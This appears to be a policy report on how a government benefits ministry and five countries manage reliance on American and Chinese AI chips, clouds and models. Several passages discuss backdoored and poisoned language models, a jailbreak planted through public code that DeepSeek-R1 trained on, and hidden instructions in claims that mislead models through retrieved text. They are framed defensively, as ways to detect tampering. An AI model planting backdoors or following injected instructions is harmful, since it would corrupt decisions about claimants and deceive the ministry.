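The Entity List restricts what companies may send to a listed firm, but it does not forbid anyone to use what that firm has already published. Washington listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and American inference providers have continued to offer its GLM models. This is the best available evidence, and it suggests that a listing would not affect the ministry's copy of a DeepSeek or Qwen model. A listing would make it harder for an American cloud company to send technical information back to the developer.

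*Treasury sanctions.* These would be much harsher, because American companies may not deal in a sanctioned company's property. A cloud company that shares revenue with the developer would have to stop paying it and would probably withdraw its ready-made version of the model. It is unclear whether hosting a customer's own copy of a freely licensed model file counts as a forbidden dealing, but the cloud company might remove it as a precaution.

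The US Commerce Department can ban foreign technology that it considers a security risk to the United States. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or updating it after a deadline, but did not penalise people who kept using it. A similar ban on Chinese models could end their sale in the United States. Its effect on an American company's data centre in Nairobi or Jakarta would depend on the ban's wording.

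A cloud company could also drop the models without any order, to please Washington or avoid the legal work. The ready-made service is the riskiest option for the benefits ministry, because the cloud company could withdraw it at short notice. A copy the ministry has installed on rented chips is safer, and one on its own machines would keep running under all these measures. But if the model runs only in the operator's Ascend hall, the ministry avoids a possible restriction on the model by relying on chips that BIS already presumes are illegal.

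### The reasons each side gives, and the effect on buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the remote access rule on military grounds, saying that Chinese companies could use rented American chips to train models that support cyber-espionage, disinformation or more effective weapons. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the United States still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business. BIS makes a narrower case for the Ascend guidance, arguing that the chips exist because someone broke US law. Commerce presents the AI Exports Program as a way to spread trusted American systems, but the program's preference for contested markets shows that it also aims to keep Chinese suppliers out.

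China's Commerce Ministry argues that Washington abuses export controls to hold China back, in breach of international law, and that the Ascend guidance denies other countries the right to develop advanced chips and AI, according to the state newspaper China Daily (2025). The argument about other countries has some force, because a government that openly buys an Ascend chip breaks none of its own laws, yet may face an American penalty over a transaction between the chip's Chinese designer and the factory that made it. But Beijing's response also binds outsiders and does nothing to compensate a buyer whom Washington punishes.

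Critics have long warned that American conditions drive customers to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued this in February 2025 against the Biden administration's worldwide limits on chip exports, which Microsoft had a commercial interest in defeating. The Trump administration abandoned those limits, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed them. In January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". His reasoning is close to the critics' and fits awkwardly with a rule that adds licence requirements for Brazil and Thailand.

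The warning is more convincing for models than for chips, which have fewer substitutes. The Atlantic Council commentary, which draws mainly on African cases, likewise finds that buyers can swap models fairly easily but are tied to their chips, data centres and cloud contracts. Bresnick and his co-authors add that, because Chinese models run on American chips, US hardware sales can undermine the US aim of selling models too.

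The combined rules probably push chip buyers away from Huawei. A government that already runs Ascend chips risks an American penalty if it keeps them and a Chinese complaint if it drops them on American instructions. A government that has never bought them faces neither problem, and a Chinese court would struggle to establish why it did not buy. Beijing's warning makes a first purchase of Ascend chips less attractive, even though the ministry issued it to defend Huawei's sales.

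## Whether a second supplier lowers the risk

Penalties for mixing US and Chinese technology give governments a reason to buy from only one of the two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski nevertheless advise governments to steer organisations towards at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, with an open-weight model as a fallback. They note that the US government gives its own agencies similar advice. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told US national security agencies to adapt models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

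A second supplier lowers the risk of a cut-off only if each supplier can run the whole service alone. A ministry that buys chips from one country and models from the other has a *chain*, in which either country can stop the service. To avoid this, it would have to pay for *full duplicates*, two complete systems that can each do the job, so that the service stops only if both are lost.

### The arithmetic of cut-offs

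Suppose power A has a 5 per cent chance (*a*) of cutting the ministry off in a given year, and power B a 3 per cent chance (*b*). These numbers are only illustrative, because there are too few past cases to estimate the real chances. A ministry that depends on A alone has a 5 per cent chance (*a*) of losing its service that year.

A chain, in which the system needs both suppliers, keeps working only if neither power acts. If the two powers decide independently, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 = 7.85 per cent, so adding the second supplier makes the ministry worse off. If either supplier can do the whole job independently of the other, and the switch between them always works, the chance is *ab* = 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15 per cent.

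Switching suppliers sometimes fails, perhaps because the backup is out of date or the one engineer who understands it is away. The ministry loses its service if A cuts it off and either B has also cut it off or the switch fails. If one switch in five fails, the chance of losing service is *a*(*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)) = 0.05 × 0.224, or about 1.1 per cent. Most of that risk comes from the switch, which the ministry controls.

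The United States and China could also restrict exports in the same week, for example during a conflict over Taiwan. If the 5 and 3 per cent risks each include the same 1 per cent chance of such a crisis, the chance of losing both systems is about 1.1 per cent, even if either could fully replace the other.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing the service |
|---|---|
| A alone | 5% |
| Chain that needs A and B | 7.85% |
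| Duplicates, independent, perfect switch | 0.15% |
| Duplicates, switch fails one time in five | 1.1% |
| Duplicates, perfect switch, 1% joint crisis | 1.1% |
| Duplicates, joint crisis and unreliable switch | 1.9% |
| A, with a backup at home that neither power can stop, and the same unreliable switch | 1.0% |

The home backup does better than the rival's system under the same conditions because a crisis between the powers does not cut it off. A real home backup can break down, however, unlike an idealised one.

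Keeping B as a backup could also provoke A into cutting off service, which is more likely to leave the ministry worse off if the backup is poorly maintained. The unreliable backup fails in 22.4 per cent of A's cut-offs, so it is worse than no backup if it multiplies A's chance of acting by more than about 4.5 (1 ÷ 0.224), from 5 per cent to over 22 per cent. With a perfect switch, the ministry would be better off than with A alone even if A were certain to act, because it would lose its service only if B acted too, a 3 per cent chance compared with 5 per cent for A alone.

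A backup supplier might make a cut-off less likely, since a threat achieves less against a customer who can switch, but nobody has measured how much a backup changes a supplier's behaviour. The American penalties described earlier mostly threaten future chip supplies, so the harm would be gradual.

### Two copies of the data

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses the standard categories of information security for AI, which are confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping the system free of unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping it running). The calculation so far covers only availability.

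A second supplier raises the risk of data exposure, because either power could obtain the files if both systems process every claim. If the yearly chances of exposure are 5 and 3 per cent and the two risks are independent, the combined chance is 7.85 per cent, the same as the chain's chance of failure. Overlap between the risks could reduce that figure, but not below 5 per cent.

The ministry can avoid most of the extra exposure by keeping the second system idle. It would keep the backup files encrypted and release the keys only after a cut-off. B could then read claims only in the few years when A had cut off service, which would raise the total chance of exposure from 5 per cent to about 5.1 per cent. This benefit disappears if both models check every claim.

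### Whether a second model would catch tampering

If the ministry sent every claim to both an American and a Chinese model, a backdoor in one might show up as a disagreement. Engineers have long used this principle. On the Airbus A310, two programs running on separate processors control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much. Comparing two programs' outputs doesn't show which one is wrong, so the design needs a safe fallback, which for the ministry is an official who reads the file.

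The method fails when both programs make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of how often that happens. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent.

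About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Several programmers, for example, forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities shared faults, so separate training had not prevented them.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI agents that ran on American models and Alibaba's Qwen. Among the 48 programs that passed the entry test, two or more failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three failed 419 times because their members shared a fault.

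Using different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among programs achieved under half the improvement that independent failures would allow, and under 30 per cent when one model had written every program.

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models and found that when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The pattern also holds for legal questions, which are similar to questions about benefit rules. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority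 vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

A panel of models can be much less diverse than its list of suppliers suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from American, Chinese and French companies on whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors were so similar that the nine were equivalent to about two independent voters. By the same formula, two models with that average correlation between their errors are equivalent to about 1.4 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9 per cent of the time. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and the questions included many on which people disagree, so the error rate would be lower on clear-cut facts.

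Pairing an American model with a Chinese one does not guarantee different mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the errors of a Google Gemma model and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 made the same optional tool choices as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 82.6 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for Anthropic's own Opus 4.1. Distillation is one possible cause, but similar habits alone do not prove it.

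These studies all concern honest mistakes. A backdoor that one power had planted in its own model would normally be missing from the other's, so a comparison should catch deliberate tampering more often than it catches ordinary error. There are exceptions:

- *Poisoned public text.* The same poisoned web page could reach both countries' models. Banerjee and Aarne describe a researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used for training, and so opened a way round DeepSeek-R1's safety rules.
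- *Distillation.* A model might inherit a backdoor from the model it learned from. In the tests in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), little of a backdoor passed through generated text, but substantially more passed when the new model also learned from the original's internal scores for each possible next word. Closed services rarely reveal those scores in full.
- *The same document.* *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a panel of Claude, Mistral and Llama whose members shared errors because they all read the same retrieved text. A claimant's hidden instructions could likewise mislead both of the ministry's models. An attack tuned to one model is less likely to fool a different one at the same time, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes, but that is no guarantee.

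Disagreements also have to be few enough for staff to read. Suppose the ministry handles 10,000 claims a month, and two models without backdoors disagree on 8 per cent of them. If a backdoor in one model wrongly approved 20 claims, staff would have to read 820 files to find them, which is a lot of work but much less than reading all 10,000.

The ministry can measure how useful the second model is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio for software checks that would work here. It divides how often the checker misses the first model's errors by how often it misses errors from another source. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently. Suppose the first model gets 4 per cent of claims wrong and the second model misses 10 per cent of the errors that staff have planted in old files. After the check, 0.4 per cent of claims would still contain an error if the ratio were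 1, and 1.2 per cent if it were 3.

Each model also needs its own security testing. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) reports that detectors tuned to one model were 92.7 per cent accurate at finding backdoors in it, but only 49.2 per cent accurate on other models, which is no better than guessing.

### Four arrangements for the benefits ministry

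The ministry's current system uses technology from both the US and China, but the two differ greatly in their ability to stop it. The US cloud company could close the account today, while the Chinese developer cannot recall the weights, and losing Huawei's support would weaken the network only over months. The risk of a sudden stop is therefore close to that of depending on the US alone, though over several years both countries matter. A supplier in either country could stop the system suddenly if the application in the US cloud sent its questions to the developer's own service in China.

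| Arrangement | Sudden stop | Who could read claims | Money and staff | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | US cloud company | US cloud company | Lowest initial cost; small team and contractor | Capacity grows with demand |
| Copy on the ministry's own machines | Neither power, quickly | Ministry and contractor | Servers bought in advance; two or three engineers | Fixed capacity |
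| Duplicate on the rival's stack | Only if both systems fail | Potentially suppliers from both powers | Close to double; two sets of skills | Answers may differ between systems |
| Split by sensitivity | Part of the service | US cloud company, for routine claims only | Small local system plus the cloud | Slower for sensitive claims at busy times |

Running the model on the ministry's own machines removes the cloud company's power to read the ministry's data or stop the service. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100 chips. One copy therefore needs two servers, and the ministry should have a third in case one breaks. Three servers at roughly $300,000 each cost about $900,000, before power, cooling and salaries.

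Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic capacity for a whole government and its critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Larger models need more machines. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its Kimi K3, which would use every chip in a ministry with eight such servers. A smaller model would be cheaper, but the ministry would have to test whether it handles difficult claims well enough. Replacing the chips could still require US permission.

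The ministry could keep the US cloud and build a second system on Huawei's Ascend chips, either in a state data centre or in Huawei's own cloud. If both systems used the same Chinese weights, the second would protect against a cut-off but would not help detect tampering with the weights, because any backdoor in them would be in both systems. For one system to be useful as a check on the other, they would need different models as well as different chips.

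Moving a model to another supplier's chips is easier than moving the rest of the system. Most AI software runs on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, and Huawei provides plug-ins that let PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework, use its Ascend chips. A contractor can therefore run a popular model on Ascend mostly by installing different software, but would have to rewrite any code tuned by hand for CUDA.

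The Ascend 910 series also does not directly support the compact number format in which DeepSeek publishes its weights. Engineers have to convert them, and the converted model may answer slightly differently, so the ministry would have to repeat its tests. Training is much harder to move to different chips than inference. The *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, after its failed training run on Ascend, trained on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's for inference.

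A government that switches suppliers also has to move the rest of the service. Tran (2026) writes in *Who Can Change Course?* that leaving a cloud provider can mean rewriting applications, transferring large datasets, replacing sign-in and monitoring services, rebuilding fine-tuned models and retraining staff. Tran uses the term "retained option value" for the practical alternatives that remain after a commitment to one technology. By that standard, an unused contract with Huawei would be worth little.

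For benefits claims, the duplicate system on Ascend chips is hard to justify. It costs nearly twice as much as a single system, exposes the ministry to American penalties and does less well than a domestic backup in a crisis affecting both suppliers. It would make more sense for a country that expected to lose all access to American chips.

The ministry could split the work by sensitivity, processing the files most likely to interest foreign intelligence, such as those of refugees and former soldiers, on a small local system and leaving routine claims in the US cloud. A cut-off would then stop only part of the service, and the local system could take over the most urgent routine claims. The weak point is sorting the files, which a cloud model cannot do without reading the sensitive ones. Caseworkers or fixed rules could sort claims by type before upload, but this may miss sensitive details,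 such as a housing claim that mentions the applicant is a refugee.

The ministry could get most of the benefit of a second supplier by using its current cloud for daily work and keeping a tested copy of the model and files on its own machines. If the ministry worries more about the cloud company's access to claims than about cost, it should run the local copy all the time.

### Blocking outgoing traffic and practising the switch

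A local copy is private only if nothing on the machines sends data out. It is safest to block all outgoing connections, including the name lookups that computers use to find websites, since malicious software can hide data in them. Staff then download updates on a separate machine, check them and carry them across. This stops secret reports to a manufacturer and any shutdown command the equipment must fetch from outside, but it cannot stop a backdoor triggered by a phrase in a claim.

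Blocking network traffic stops automatic security updates, so a ministry that doesn't install them itself could end up with less secure machines than it had in the cloud. Some software also stops working if it can't check its licence online. The ministry can find out whether its software does this by running the system disconnected for a few weeks before relying on it. In the US cloud, the ministry can block its own servers' traffic but not the provider's access to the underlying machines.

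Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regularly testing the switch from a hosted model to one at home. A useful drill is to block access to the cloud account without warning and have caseworkers process a day of invented claims on the backup. Staff should record how long the switch takes, which recent files are missing and how much the backup's answers differ from the hosted model's. They should also check that they can log in, because a backup that relies on an American company's sign-in service would fail along with the cloud.

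Passing a few drills is weak evidence that the switch to a second supplier will work. A switch that fails one time in five would still pass twelve monthly drills in a row about 7 per cent of the time. Drills are more useful for finding faults to repair. In the earlier example without a joint crisis, repairs that cut the failure rate from one in five to one in twenty would lower the yearly chance of losing the service from 1.1 to 0.4 per cent.

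## How five countries handle dependence on both

Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Singapore, Brazil and Kenya all have American and Chinese technology in or around their public services. The UAE's leading AI company sided with the United States in return for chips. Singapore chooses suppliers separately for each layer of technology, and Brazil keeps its more sensitive data in state-run data centres that use foreign cloud technology. Malaysia has tried to keep the choice open, while Kenya has mostly taken what lenders and investors offered.

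| Country | From the United States | From China | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Nvidia chips; Google's AI assistant for officials | Huawei technology in Telekom Malaysia's cloud; Huawei and ZTE for the second 5G network | Ericsson for the first 5G network |
| UAE | Nvidia chips; Microsoft's cloud; OpenAI's models | Huawei in mobile networks; Alibaba's Qwen under one national model | Domestic cloud operator |
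| Singapore | Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds; Nvidia chips | Qwen under some national models | Ericsson and Nokia for the main 5G networks |
| Brazil | Amazon, Google and Oracle cloud technology | Huawei cloud technology and mobile equipment | State-owned operators |
| Kenya | Microsoft's cloud, planned | Huawei-built data centre, fibre and police cameras | The UAE's G42, as planned builder |

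### Malaysia's one-day Huawei announcement

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend AI servers "at national scale". She said Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units by 2026 and that the Chinese company DeepSeek would provide a model, according to *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today.

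The system in place that day was much smaller. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs* describes a cloud service that a Malaysian firm, Skyvast, ran on one server with eight Ascend chips. Skyvast and a Chinese firm, Leadyo, planned to reach 3,000 chips later.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". The next day Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei and gave no reason. Kamil (2025), in *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI*, reports that the trade ministry then said the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project, and that Huawei denied having sold Ascend chips to the government. Both statements could be true if private firms were paying for the project, but they do not explain why a deputy minister had launched it.

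Some Trump officials took the retraction as proof that the week-old US guidance against Ascend chips was working. The timing supports this view, but Malaysia was also negotiating over US tariffs that month, so the guidance was not the only pressure. The episode is good evidence that the government would not defend a Huawei project in public, but weaker evidence that it had given up on Huawei. The trade ministry said that same week that Malaysia would obey all applicable export control laws and kept its sovereign right to set its own policy.

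### Malaysia's promises to Washington

Five months later Malaysia put some of its position in writing. The two countries signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 26 October 2025, which set the US tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 per cent. The text, published by Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, has three provisions that affect a government's choice of AI supplier:

- *Export controls.* Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to stop its companies undermining them.
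- *Blacklists.* The same article commits Malaysia to cooperate "with a view to" restricting its nationals' dealings with firms on the US Entity List. This is a weaker duty than a ban.
- *State companies.* Under Article 6.2, state-owned or state-controlled companies must buy on commercial grounds and may not discriminate against American goods or services.

The United States promised much less about technology. If it decides that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may" consider that when applying its export controls, but the agreement guarantees neither chips nor faster licences. Yin, writing for Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute, called the deal a blueprint for US influence. Yin's concern about lost policy freedom fits the wording of Article 5.2, which covers controls that Malaysia had no part in writing.

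The agreement has never taken effect. That required an exchange of written notices, and Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that Malaysia never ratified it. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs the agreement was based on. The next month Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the agreement "null and void", according to The Star's *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). Neither government formally gave notice of termination, so RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, considered the agreement's legal status unclear.

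Both governments have since relied on the agreement, although Johari had called it void and Malaysia's commitments under it never became binding. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs of up to 18 per cent on Malaysian goods, and said the rate could reach 25 per cent if Malaysia did not meet its commitments satisfactorily. Johari replied that the total should not exceed the 19 per cent Washington had promised, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). The final rates are due in the first quarter of 2027.

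### The 2 billion ringgit project

Malaysia's 2026 budget gave the communications regulator, MCMC, 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) to build a "Sovereign AI Cloud", according to MDEC, the state agency for the digital economy. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for the project, which the US guidance names (story carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*). Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* says that nobody had signed anything.

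After a public tender, the government chose Telekom Malaysia (TM), a state-linked telecom company, as the main operator. TM's cloud already uses Huawei technology, and its AI computing service runs on Nvidia chips. In July 2026, the company offered public servants every layer from the network to finished applications within what it called a sovereign framework (TM 2026). In *Cloud Alpha Edge CAE The National Platform Advancing Digital Resilience*, TM warns that relying on foreign cloud platforms can bring legal, operational and geopolitical risks. This is a sales argument, but it also applies to TM's own dependence on Huawei.

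The project is meant to keep government data, including military and intelligence material, in Malaysia. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has named the US CLOUD Act as an obstacle. "I do not consider that law reasonable," he told students in April 2026.

His objection is a good reason to avoid an American cloud company but a poor reason to prefer Huawei's Ascend chips. If Telekom Malaysia ran Malaysian files on Nvidia chips in its own building, Nvidia would not hold the files and could not be made to hand them over. The case for Ascend would have to rest on price or on the risk that Washington blocks chip sales, which is real enough given the licence rule that followed in November.

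American officials said Huawei hardware should not handle intelligence, especially material that other governments had shared with Malaysia, and some were annoyed that American companies had not had enough chance to compete. The concern about intelligence is more serious for Malaysia, because allies can respond by sharing less. Malaysian security officials were due in Washington in late September to discuss the matter, and the government was considering a second tender in which Nvidia could bid. By early December, the government had not announced a decision.

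Malaysia has continued to deal with both sides. In 2025 it gave about 445,000 officials access to Google's Gemini assistant. The cyber security agency and MCMC, the regulator that holds the 2 billion ringgit, signed a memorandum with IBM on AI and quantum computing in July (IBM, 2026). Huawei has a memorandum with the Malaysian company Awantec to promote its cloud and AI services to federal and state bodies, according to The Sun's *Awantec-Huawei partnership to drive digitalisation of Malaysia’s public sector*. Anwar defended a second 5G network partly because it would let Huawei take part, and the operator later signed memorandums with Huawei and ZTE (IEEE ComSoc, *Malaysia’s U Mobile signs MoU’s with Huawei and ZTE*). Memorandums are easy to sign and rarely binding, so these show that Malaysia wants options but not that it could use them in a crisis.

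### The cost of the November restrictions

Malaysia's losses so far have come from its dependence on Nvidia chips. In early November 2026 a scandal broke over whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China through its Malaysian arm. Data centres made up 43.9 per cent of all investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 per cent in 2021. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The deals stalled before the new US licence rule appeared on 19 November, so the expectation of controls was enough to stop lenders.

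Malaysia was poorly placed to reassure others about who was using its data centres and where its chips were going. By industry estimates, about half of its data-centre capacity served the Chinese market, and Malaysian law did not require operators to disclose their users. Since July 2025 the government had required permits to export American AI chips, but not to import them.

Malaysia then moved quickly towards Washington's position. Johari said he would instruct all 117 approved data-centre projects to comply once the United States had explained its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Goh's *US AI chip blacklist* (2026) reports that on 24 November the government urged operators to cut ties with the seven firms Washington had just blacklisted. This is roughly what the trade agreement asked for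 on the Entity List. Malaysia did it without being legally bound to because its data centres need American chips, which suggests that control over chips gives Washington more influence than the treaty text does.

### The United Arab Emirates: choosing a side for chips

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, once worked closely with Huawei and invested in Chinese technology firms. American officials feared that the company could pass US technology to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. A few weeks later the chair of a US House committee asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42, and the company's investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings.

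Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The companies backed the deal with an assurance agreement on security and compliance with US trade rules, which they developed with the US and UAE governments. The *New York Times* reported that G42 had agreed to strip Chinese equipment out of its operations. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. Microsoft therefore enforces much of a bargain between two states, and outsiders cannot check how well it does so because the full agreement is not public.

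Chips followed in stages, each with more conditions:

| Date | What Washington allowed | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2025 | Microsoft could build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE | Microsoft had to keep out people working for Chinese organisations |
| May 2025 | Plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi | The UAE promised to align its security rules with Washington's and to finance equally large data centres in the United States |
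| September 2025 | Microsoft could add the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Cybersecurity, physical security and customer checks |
| November 2025 | G42 itself could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips | Security and reporting requirements |

G42 received a licence in its own name almost two years after its public break with Chinese suppliers. In the meantime, an American company controlled the chips in the UAE that the licences covered.

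Abu Dhabi's government systems now rely heavily on American technology. In 2025 the Abu Dhabi government agreed with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 subsidiary, to build a sovereign cloud meant to handle more than 11 million interactions a day between residents, companies and government bodies. Core42's controls limit who can see the data, but the cloud still depends on Microsoft's Azure platform. If Washington ordered Microsoft to stop providing it, Core42 would have local staff and buildings but no other platform of the same size.

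The UAE still uses Chinese technology. Its two main telecom companies, e& and du, have built 5G networks with Huawei equipment. The US government wanted Huawei removed from those networks before it would sell the UAE F-35 fighter jets, and the UAE suspended the talks in 2021. Alibaba opened a second cloud data centre in Dubai in October 2025. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen and running on chips from the American company Cerebras. The university has since moved the series to its own base model.

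So the UAE chose American technology at the layers where the United States had something to sell, and kept its Chinese suppliers elsewhere. The US government has accepted this so far, perhaps because its main concern is where American chips end up, and using a downloaded copy of Qwen sends no American technology to China.

Siding with the United States did not protect the UAE from the only large cut-off so far. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models applied to foreigners everywhere, and Washington exempted only American partners. G42's two years of assurances had secured chips, but nothing in the public record suggests that they also secured a promise of continued service for hosted models.

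### Singapore: a Chinese base for some national models

Singapore's government runs many of its less sensitive systems on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Its technology agency, GovTech, is also a customer of Google's disconnected cloud, which runs on site without an internet link. The main 5G operators chose Ericsson and Nokia, although a smaller one, TPG, bought from Huawei. Singtel, the largest, has launched an AI centre with Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the layers that carry official data are therefore American or European.

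Singapore uses Chinese technology at the model layer, in SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for South-East Asian languages. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION with public money. It designed the first versions itself and adapted later ones from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 AI Singapore and Alibaba released a version built on Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it further on more than 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) from the region's languages.

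AI Singapore had released a Gemma version of the same generation three months before and still offers it, so some newspapers overstated the change when they described it as Singapore dropping American models for Chinese ones. AI Singapore had technical reasons to try Qwen, which supports far more languages than most American open models. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) note in *The Other AI Race* that Alibaba claims 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3, against 12 for Meta's Llama 4, but they doubt that the real gap is that wide.

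The national models have limited safeguards. AI Singapore publishes the weights, so anyone can inspect and test them, and it runs a public set of tests called SEA-HELM. The tests cover language ability, knowledge of local culture and some aspects of safety, such as recognising toxic text, but they do not search for hidden triggers. AI Singapore warns in its documentation that it has not aligned the models for safety and tells developers to do their own safety work. It has also built separate models that filter prompts and answers for harmful content in local languages.

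These measures are reasonable for a research release, but a ministry could not use them to determine whether Qwen contains a backdoor. Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments showed that a backdoor can survive further training. American testers found that the political slant in Chinese models was strongest in Chinese, one of Singapore's official languages, so a Singaporean ministry should test for it in that language.

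Singapore is also protected by having a copy of the weights, because nobody can withdraw the Qwen version. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, AI Singapore could build the next generation on Gemma again or on another base. It would have to pay again for training and testing, but it has the staff and has now done this several times. Few countries have shown that they can change the base of a national model.

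The November 2026 chip licence rule covers Singapore as well as Malaysia, despite Singapore's good relations with Washington and mostly non-Chinese networks. According to Teoh, Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States when they investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025. Singapore could therefore face restrictions over smuggling that it had tried to investigate. There is no public record of its ministries being cut off from any service they use, apart from the worldwide cut-off in June 2026. Its fallback models have not been tested as replacements.

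### Brazil: foreign technology in state-run data centres

Brazil comes closest to the arrangement a benefits ministry might copy. Two federal companies process much of the state's data. Serpro runs systems for taxes and customs, and Dataprev runs them for pensions and social benefits. Both offer other agencies a government cloud that uses technology from Huawei and from American suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Oracle. The two companies keep the equipment for the most protected services in their own data centres, where their staff operate it. Less sensitive systems can use commercial clouds.

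This arrangement divides the work more by type of data than by supplier. A claimant's pension file can stay with Dataprev while a ministry's public website runs on a commercial cloud. The state also gets two competing technologies within the same arrangement, which helps with prices. But Huawei's service is not a full duplicate of Amazon's, so an agency would have to rebuild and test its application before moving from one to the other.

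The arrangement's protection against a US order depends on who holds the encryption keys and whether the suppliers' engineers can log in remotely. Serpro and Dataprev emphasise where the data is located and their control over operations. No publicly known independent audit covers the keys and remote support across all the suppliers, so control may differ between services.

Brazil had earlier separated its federal government's network from its commercial ones. Its 2021 auction of 5G frequencies did not ban Huawei, on which Brazilian operators already relied heavily, but it required the winners to pay for a separate private network for the federal government. Suppliers to that network had to meet corporate governance standards comparable to those of Brazil's stock exchange, which observers read as a way to exclude Huawei without naming it. The compromise let operators keep their equipment and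 avoided an open dispute with either the United States or China.

The pressure increased in 2025, when President Trump raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50 per cent, partly over the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. In July Washington imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge in charge of the case, and lifted them in December. While the sanctions were in force, American companies could not lawfully serve him, just as they could not serve the sanctioned prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. No federal cloud service is publicly known to have stopped. The sanctions named one person, so they do not show whether Serpro or Dataprev could keep working if Washington sanctioned either company directly.

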